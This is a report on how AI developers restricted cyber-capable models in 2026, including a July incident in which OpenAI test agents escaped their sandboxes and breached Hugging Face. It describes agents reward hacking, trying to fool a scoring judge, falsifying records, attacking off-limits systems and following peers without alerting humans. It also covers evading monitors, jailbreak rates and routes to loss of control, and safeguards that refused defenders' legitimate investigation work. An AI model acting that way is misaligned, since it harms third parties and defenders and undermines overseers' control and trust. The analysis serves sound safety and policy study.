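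Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is hard to explain as a judgement about extinction, because the company's policy on the most severe harms has no cyber threshold. Anthropic may still think cyberattacks could cause harm on that scale, since an attack could in principle destabilise global systems. But the risk of criminals having access to thousands of unfixed software flaws would be reason enough to hold the model back.

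A developer would also restrict a model it believed could end humanity, so the restriction is not evidence that the danger is small. A reviewer needs the scenario behind the decision to tell how large a harm the developer has in mind, including who would attack, what would fail and why the victims could not recover.

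## When the model itself is the attacker

In all the scenarios so far, a person decided to attack and used a model to do it. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical in September 2026, it named a second route to severe cyber harm, in which the model takes unauthorised action without any user asking for anything malicious. Vetting customers does not prevent this, because a model can take such action inside the company before it has any customers. This had already happened in July, when agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

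### Hacking and loss of control

People usually recover from cybercrime, and criminals need a working economy to spend what they steal. But people might not recover from a loss of control, in which they could no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Hacking skill is therefore more closely linked to existential risk when the attacker is a model than when it is a criminal.

If a model pursued a goal that its developers had not intended, they could retrain it, turn it off or keep it away from anything important, but all these measures depend on secure computers. To get round them, the model would have to break out of the environment it runs in and then gain computing power, passwords or money outside it. It could also break into the systems that train the next model and change the data or the scoring so that its successor had the same goal. A model that was bad at hacking would probably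 fail to break out of its environment.

Skill at hacking would not be enough, though. The model would need a goal that outlasted a single task, and its many copies would have to pursue that goal consistently. It would have to hide its plans from the people who read its records, or move faster than they could respond. A frontier model also needs a lot of specialised hardware, so an escaped copy would have to find somewhere to run and keep running there while its developers looked for it. To threaten humanity's survival, it would also need a way to do irreversible harm or to stop people from ever regaining control, and breaking into companies provides neither by itself. A Critical rating is evidence about the model's hacking skill but not about these other requirements.

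### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark in which models build exploits for known flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that block such work for customers. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been working separately used that server to exchange messages and reach the internet.

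*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face without human direction. Some 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could redact confidential information.

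Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

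Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a group of research machines. That day, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, regained control of the software server using material that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI says Astra itself had no part in the Hugging Face attack and that the incident did not affect customer data.

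OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop it. The agents then overloaded the software server until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

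### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for answers elsewhere, and Hugging Face hosts data from similar tests.

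Wijk and colleagues think that most agents were looking for information about the scoring program more than for the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which describes a judge that checks how a model obtained its flag, and they were trying to learn how this judge worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

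Of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour, about 60 seemed to be mainly targeting the scoring program, and about 30 seemed to be mainly targeting solutions or records of earlier attempts. These figures are rough because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, classify the agents' goals and did not have time to check its work in detail. They also could not question the main model.

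Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one carried on anyway, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it." During the main phase of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. A few refused. One agent asked the others whether it could politely email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The investigators found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it.

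Agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these changes were small experiments aimed at the automated judge. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive people, though they could have missed better-hidden attempts. The agents often tried to get past automated security checks.

Chasing a score doesn't fully explain why agents helped each other. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, to get information for the others. In most of the cases Wijk and colleagues describe, the agents had little to lose because they were near the end of their run or expected the judge to disqualify them anyway. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, and it thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of that training.

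### The training pause

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. It also paused training of some of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks. OpenAI says it used the pause to isolate its systems better, monitor more of the work and strengthen the training that teaches models to stay within their limits. The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

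The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. This training had probably contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the test's own systems, copied the original and received a high score. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs used to produce the research model and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common as the run went on.

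Two weeks is long enough to close the routes the agents had used, but it is a short time to establish that training no longer rewards this behaviour, especially as OpenAI says it can't ensure that every training task has a legitimate solution. The company is now trying to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping, which addresses the cause more directly than a stronger sandbox does.

Other developers had similar incidents, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's software server. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google also disclosed breaches in 2026. But the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during hacking tests,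 so they are weak evidence of what a model would do in ordinary work such as entering invoices.

### Testing whether models stay within scope

Evaluators can test for this behaviour with a honeypot, a system that looks vulnerable but that the model is not permitted to attack. OpenAI built one from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when it could not solve the task. The company tested the models in a simulated environment, without their usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

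In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber attacked an out-of-scope service in 0.07% of honeypot tests, and in none when it had the safety instructions that customers' copies receive, according to Help Net Security. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* gives a rate of 5.51% for the model's predecessor.

AISI got a much less reassuring result with an early version of Astra. With OpenAI's misuse filters off, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Such attacks reach their victims through software they trust, as NotPetya did. Nobody asked the model to carry one out, and the targets were outside the scope of its task.

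| Test | What it counts | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, September | Attempts on off-limits systems | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% | Astra: 0% |
| OpenAI, November | Attacks on an out-of-scope service | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 5.51% | GPT-6 Cyber: 0.07% |
| AISI, September | Completed attacks on out-of-scope targets | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | Astra, early version: 29.2% |

OpenAI's tests suggest that newer models stay within their limits much more reliably, while AISI's test suggests the opposite. This may be because AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. In an invented example, Sol tries the attack in 63% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those, while Astra tries in only 40% and succeeds in 73% of those. Sol would then complete the attack in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, even though Astra tries less often. AISI's result still shows that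 Astra sometimes leaves its scope, which OpenAI's result of zero could not have shown.

The models' training may explain more of the difference. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). A honeypot modelled on the same incident therefore shows whether the model learned from that training. It is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to an unfamiliar temptation, which AISI's supply-chain attack may have been. AISI's version of Astra also differed from the one OpenAI released.

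Instructions also affect how often models attack. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym honeypot test with the instructions and software that its customers get, models in some tests attacked infrastructure at less than a hundredth of the earlier rate. A test with minimal instructions is therefore better evidence about how models behave in research environments than about how they behave for customers.

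### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave well because it has recognised the honeypot. Developers look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while it works through a problem. This check is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra succeeded when OpenAI told it to underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

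Astra did these things on instruction, so the results show that it could hide misbehaviour, but not that it does so without being told to. They still weaken some of the evidence in its favour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors relied on the chain of thought, part of that difference could come from Astra revealing less. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

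Models do not always behave better when they notice a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that they were being tested, and their reasoning about how the test would score them was a main reason for the attack. So a reviewer can't correct for test awareness simply by assuming that the real rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one.

### Small rates and large numbers of agents

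Even an accurate rate of 0.07% can matter, because developers run so many agents. If 20,000 agents each had a 0.07% chance of attacking something off limits, about 14 would attack. Finding no attacks is not much more reassuring unless there are very many tests. If 300 tests produced no attacks, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the attack rate would still be about 1.2%.

These calculations also treat the agents as independent, but in July the agents influenced one another. A single agent started the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others were using it. One agent that had objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems went ahead after another agent told it to. A honeypot that tests agents one at a time would miss this effect. A better test would put hundreds of agents together, have one of them propose an attack and count how many follow.

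### Loss of control or a badly run test

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The events fit that description because the agents broke out of their environment, obtained resources outside it and kept going for days after recognising that they had no permission. They also took on goals from each other that nobody at OpenAI had given them. OpenAI understood what was happening only after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

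Others mainly see a badly isolated test and models trying to get a good score. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things." This reading explains why the agents chose Hugging Face, why so many had impossible tasks and why so few tried to hide from people. It also explains why one of the main coordinating agents seemed to lose interest when other agents found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test. OpenAI's own review supports the criticism of its setup. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

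The two readings are compatible, since the first describes what the agents did and the second explains why. The harmless-sounding motive is only partly reassuring, because Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion whether the agents wanted power or a better score, and developers will go on making mistakes in their tests. But the motive is important for judging existential risk. An agent that wants a score has no obvious reason to continue once the test ends, copy itself elsewhere or influence its successors. OpenAI's summary describes no attempt by the agents to copy themselves elsewhere or influence their successors.

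The incident is therefore good evidence that models have some of the skills that a loss of control would require, and will use them without permission under pressure. It is much weaker evidence that any model has a lasting goal of its own. The score-chasing explanation also does not show that a model in a secure environment would be safe, because good isolation could be all that prevents it from acting on the same tendencies. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

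Further tests could help show whether agents have a lasting goal or are only pursuing a score. Evaluators could give agents solvable tasks, tell them truthfully how the scoring works and leave off-limits systems within reach on a simulated network. Agents pursuing only the score should then ignore those systems. If they still collected passwords or administrator rights, especially after finishing their tasks, the case for a lasting goal, the more dangerous explanation, would be considerably stronger.

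## Choosing who may use the model

Choosing who may use the model is probably a developer's strongest control against attacks that people start. The table lists the options from most to least open.

| Who can use the model | Attackers it stops | Defenders it shuts out | What must hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, as an open-weight model | Only those who can't afford to run it | Those who can't afford to run it | The model adds little to what attackers already have |
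| Anyone, with safeguards | Most casual and unskilled attackers | People whose security work looks like an attack | The safeguards resist people who try to get round them |
| Vetted users, with fuller access | Those who can't pass the checks or steal an account | People without the right documents, employer or nationality | The checks catch impostors, and users protect their accounts |
| A small group of partners | Nearly everyone except thieves and spies | Nearly all defenders, including the makers of less famous software | Partners keep their access secure and fix flaws that matter to everyone else |
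| The developer's own staff | All outsiders except thieves | All outside defenders | The company's security holds against thieves, its own staff and the model |

Publishing a model's parameters is the one choice a developer can't reverse, and anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing hacking requests. Some Chinese developers have therefore started to weaken the hacking ability itself. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the parameters of its newest flagship Qwen model. China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed in October to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

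Weakening a model's hacking ability works only if that ability is hard to restore. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers can remove a downloaded model's safety training and train it further for hacking.

Developers have also begun to sell the results of security work without giving customers unrestricted access to the model. Anthropic's business customers can have its restricted model Mythos 5.2 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, even if Anthropic hasn't vetted them for cyber work, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI began offering something similar in November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes agents that test a customer's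 web application within set boundaries and later check that the repair blocks the exploit. Such a service would suit the makers of the wholesaler's remote-access program, who want a list of flaws and don't need to direct the model themselves. But the seller has to check that customers have a right to test the software they submit, or a criminal could order a list of flaws in someone else's software.

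### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, although its policy didn't require it to. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could look for flaws in important software.

Anthropic limited access mainly because it could not yet let the public use the model safely. In the announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it said it first needed better safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Willison, who was not among the partners, thought the risks were credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

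The other reason was that the advantage would not last. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic wanted defenders to find flaws and change their working habits before then.

The same post announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this widely relied on is sensible if places are scarce, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. It helps the wholesaler less, because its remote-access program may come from a firm too small to be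 invited.

Choosing partners by hand also left out whole countries at first. Project Glasswing began without any Indian members. India's software industry association reportedly wrote to Anthropic to point out that Indian firms maintain code used around the world (The Tech Portal, *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The June expansion included India.

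Anthropic relied more on trust in its partners than on filters. According to *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of the model's documentation, classifiers monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block anything. This keeps false alarms from interrupting a defender's work. But if an intruder took over a partner's account, the classifiers could only alert Anthropic, and someone would have to act on the alert.

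### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model with safeguards against hacking and some biological work, and says Anthropic would lift some safeguards for Mythos 5. In November, Anthropic released their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the same way. Help Net Security confirms that the 5.2 versions share one underlying model, with stricter safeguards in Fable.

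A test of the underlying model's ability therefore applies to both products, but a safeguard test applies to only one. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, the customer instead gets a reply from Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

The release came a week after Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general access. Anthropic probably accepted cruder safeguards than it wanted, though it may have made progress that week. Its earlier post had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. Blocking most security work is much easier than blocking only the harmful part, but it also blocks legitimate users.

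Anthropic has since tried to reduce that drawback. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says its safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks doesn't establish that they are, because a looser filter would also block less. An outside tester could check the claim by trying the same attacks on both versions.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

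Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not demanded a general shutdown.

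The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed the cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to the summary *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic had reviewed the method and found that it worked only in narrow circumstances and exposed minor, known flaws. The company disagreed with the order and said other public models could do as much.

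If Anthropic's description is right, the order was out of proportion to the danger. But it was Anthropic's own product that had been stopped, and the government may have known of something worse. Nationality is also a poor test of intent, since a criminal in Ohio would pass it and a hospital's security team in Canada would not.

By 27 June the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days in all. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) stresses that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. A defender who relies on a restricted model for daily work therefore needs a backup tool.

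### Anthropic's three tiers

In October Anthropic replaced the hand-picked list with a programme that security workers can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
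| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and exploit building | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual proves their identity with a government document and may have to take a live photograph. A company's own test-attack team must also show, for example, that its members hold professional certificates or have published research, and that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the original partners will move to that tier. No tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data.

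The rules also apply after approval. A criminal who can't pass the checks could steal an API key, the code that lets a program use the model under a customer's account. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys in the lowest tier and will require a login method that resists phishing. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit in either of the higher tiers, all its teams lose access until it is back within the limit.

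A security firm needs separate approval to use the models for clients. Clients may receive reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, but may not prompt the models themselves. The wholesaler, which would never apply for access itself, could get help through such a firm.

By 1 December, Anthropic had also opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted US public-sector cybersecurity teams through a separate Amazon cloud for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

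### What OpenAI gives to whom

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first security model of 2026, soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. According to the security site AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI limited the model to verified defenders on 30 April. In August OpenAI reorganised its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, while Daybreak Red also gives them models trained for security research.

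OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

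OpenAI says that Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model. This makes almost no difference to requests to build exploits, because the model's training still leads it to refuse them. Blue mainly helps customers with ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code or investigating an intrusion. Anyone who needs to build exploits has to qualify for Red.

Astra went on general sale in September, but OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work, with Daybreak Blue customers to follow. OpenAI expected the safeguards to inconvenience users more than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It was also stricter about refusing requests from accounts it judged to be higher risk.

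GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, had the tightest limits. At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it, and OpenAI planned to add the other approved customers over the following weeks. Early users included Mozilla and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to IBTimes Australia. By default, programs can reach the model only from networks that OpenAI has approved, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer on the same day. OpenAI is thus giving each new model to a few users first and widening access to the old one when a stronger one replaces it.

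### How well the barriers hold

In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths, to 8.5%. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own training. Separate filters also check requests, so fewer than 8.5% may succeed against the complete product.

But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a method that fails once will often fail again and one that works can be reused. So the developer also has to notice repeated attempts and close the account. OpenAI says it has a rapid-response team that handles new jailbreaks around the clock.

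A lie about a request's purpose can also defeat safeguards that judge only the request. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how, in 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state misused one of the company's commercial coding agents by presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and the attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign only after it had begun. An identity check makes this kind of lie harder to sustain, because the attacker also needs a believable employer.

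How much harder vetting makes misuse depends on the check. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics company, says he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine a piece of code and in two hours found a severe flaw that could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it, and the maintainers fixed it. Blue refuses 98% of advanced requests, but his result shows that people who pass only a light check can still get dangerous abilities from it. Justicz believes that OpenAI has since made Blue worse at finding flaws.

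Outsiders can also gain access through small partner programmes. Some reportedly reached Mythos through a contractor's environment, without having to persuade Anthropic that they were defenders. Each new partner brings its own staff and suppliers, so the risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. If each partner had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200.

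A competitor can copy some of a model's ability without breaking in, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and the copy may have none of the original's safeguards. Anthropic says the techniques it now uses in Fable 5.2 reduced the amount of data collected for distillation by 90–99%. That figure doesn't show how much weaker the copies became.

### A four-month head start

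A limited release helps only if defenders use the head start it gives them. Respondents to the GovAI survey on computer worms disagreed about how much safeguards or a four-month head start for defenders would help, and too few of them were cybersecurity experts for the survey to settle the question. Partners' use of Mythos Preview is more concrete evidence.

Some of the partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm says would previously have taken a larger team months. But these are the partners' own reports, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Without the number fixed, outsiders cannot tell how much the head start improved security.

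Fixing flaws seems to be slower than finding them. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and fixing them, and it now advises technology managers to set aside more staff for this work. If partners find 1,000 flaws during a head start and fix 100, the other 900 are left for attackers to rediscover when the model goes on general sale. Four months may also be too short for customers like the wholesaler, which took three months just to install an existing update.

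### "One hand tied"

Many security workers say the limits hinder them more than their opponents. In *The safety penalty*, published by the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow teams responding to attacks while their adversaries work without constraints. Axios reported in August that models were refusing a high share of many defenders' requests.

The best example is OpenCode, an open-source platform. Attackers broke in, obtained its keys to services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and kept up the attack for two days. According to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which relays an Axios report, leading models at first helped the team investigate. The models stopped helping when the team tried to upload code that might be malicious, which investigators have to examine. OpenCode needed special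 access from OpenAI to continue.

Saxe generalises the complaint, arguing that the strongest cyber abilities should be widely available on developers' servers, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into any organisation they choose, so a better model helps them less. Attackers also have open-weight models, and Saxe thinks they are unlikely to rely much on a developer's servers, where staff can watch and block them.

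Developers reply that an attacker could send the same requests, so they have to check who is asking. Anthropic set up its programme to do this. The check can be quick, and a researcher writing for AppSec Santa describes being refused by Claude in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

Saxe is right that a ban would hurt defenders, but his case for open access depends on attackers gaining little from it. The 2025 spying campaign is evidence against this, because a state-backed group chose a commercial model that its developer could monitor. Open-weight models were also weaker in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. While that gap lasts, restricting closed models keeps attackers from using capabilities they can't get by downloading an open-weight model.

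The complaint is much stronger in emergencies. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is as long as the attack on OpenCode lasted. Security teams should therefore apply before they need access, but many small organisations have no security team and won't apply in advance. Developers could help by offering temporary access to organisations under attack, limited to analysing the malicious code and closing accounts the intruder has taken over.

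### A worked choice

Suppose a developer has a new model that can find and exploit flaws in programs like the wholesaler's remote-access software. The developer estimates that public access without safeguards would lead to $10 billion of added harm over the first four months. Defenders would prevent $6 billion of harm from attacks if they could all use the model freely. Ordinary customers, who want help with tasks like invoicing, would gain $1 billion.

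Red-team tests suggest that 30% of the danger of public access would remain with safeguards, and 2% with vetting. Open weights would double the danger. The developer estimates what share of the defensive benefit each option would preserve. The table gives the results in billions of dollars. All the figures here are invented.

| Option | Added harm | Harm prevented | Ordinary benefit | Net benefit |
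| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | 20 | 6 | 1 | −13 |
| Public, with safeguards | 3 | 1.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Public, with safeguards, plus fuller access for vetted users | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Vetted users only | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Fifty partners | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.45 |
| The developer's own staff | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The developer should start by giving access only to vetted users. Limiting access to fifty partners would be safer, but it would leave too many flaws unfixed. The smaller group would be the better choice only if vetting let through about a fifth or more of the danger.

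Adding a public version would be better than vetted access alone if its safeguards left less than 22% of the danger:

4.8 + 1 − 0.2 − 10*s* > 3.4, so *s* < 0.22

Here *s* is the share of the danger that remains. The tests gave an estimate of 30%, so the developer should either improve the safeguards or wait.

After four months, maintainers have fixed many of the flaws, so suppose unrestricted public access would now add $4 billion of harm over the next four months, while free use by all defenders would prevent $3 billion. Vetted access alone would have a net benefit of $1.72 billion. Adding a public version with the same safeguards would raise this to $2.12 billion, so the developer should now release the public version.

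That decision depends on the 30% figure. At the new level of danger, the public version is worth adding only if its safeguards leave less than 40% of the danger of public access. Anterola and colleagues guessed that safety filters leave 45–60%. If the real figure were in that range, the developer should limit the model to vetted users for another four months, even though it had concluded from its own tests that the model was ready.

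## Judging afterwards whether the restriction was justified

After a developer restricts a model, it has to review the decision, and outsiders will ask whether the restriction was needed. The longest such argument is about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. People disagree about what the model could do, how much harm a public release would have caused, and who should have made the decision.

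Someone can agree with Anthropic on one of these questions and disagree on another. Schneier and Lie accept that the model's successes are impressive but object to a company deciding alone. Lewis denies that any AI product creates an existential risk but expects Mythos to cause a damaging surge in crime. Calling all three "sceptics" hides the fact that the evidence that would change Lewis's mind is different from the evidence that would change Schneier and Lie's.

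### Crying wolf

One argument against Anthropic is that it had a financial motive to call its model too dangerous to release, because doing so also signals to investors that nobody else has one as good. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI developers need enormous amounts of capital and may have no lasting technical lead over one another. They suggest that some announcements about dangerous models spread "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". The Torment Nexus' *Anthropic's new Mythos model* adds that such warnings can attract customers and persuade governments to let AI companies shape their own regulation. It compares the companies to the boy who cried wolf, and names the venture capitalist David Sacks as a recent proponent of this kind of argument.

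Critics also have a precedent in GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld because it feared misinformation, a fear that proved exaggerated. Fat Tail Daily (2026), an investment newsletter, traces the habit of raising such fears to Dario Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and calls his warnings "a recurring product launch strategy".

These are good reasons to check Anthropic's claims, but they don't show the claims are false, since a company can profit from a true warning. Anthropic also gave up public sales of its best model for two months and offered its partners up to $100 million in free use. A critic could reply that free use costs Anthropic less than the list price and wins customers, so the company's motive remains unclear.

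The forecast of harm from GPT-2 was wrong, but it is one case and concerned a different kind of harm from hacking. GPT-2 is more useful as an example of how to test such a forecast fairly, because OpenAI eventually released the full model and everyone could see what followed. Nobody has run that test on Mythos Preview. Anthropic released a similar model, Fable 5, in June, but it has safeguards against hacking, so its release doesn't show what would happen if Mythos Preview were released without them.

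Anthropic's commercial interest also reversed that month, when the US government stopped it from offering Fable 5 to foreigners. According to a second-hand report by Coinlive, Sacks said Anthropic had called the weakness in Fable's safeguards "not serious", while the government and the testers disagreed. If the report is accurate, the company was playing down a danger that threatened its sales, and Sacks was relaying a warning about it. Neither side's general attitude to danger is a reliable guide to a particular claim.

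### What the small models were given

The most serious technical challenge came from Aisle, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort describes taking flaws that Anthropic had showcased and testing them on small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight models, the smallest of which cost 11 cents per million tokens, found the FreeBSD flaw behind one of Mythos Preview's best-known exploits.

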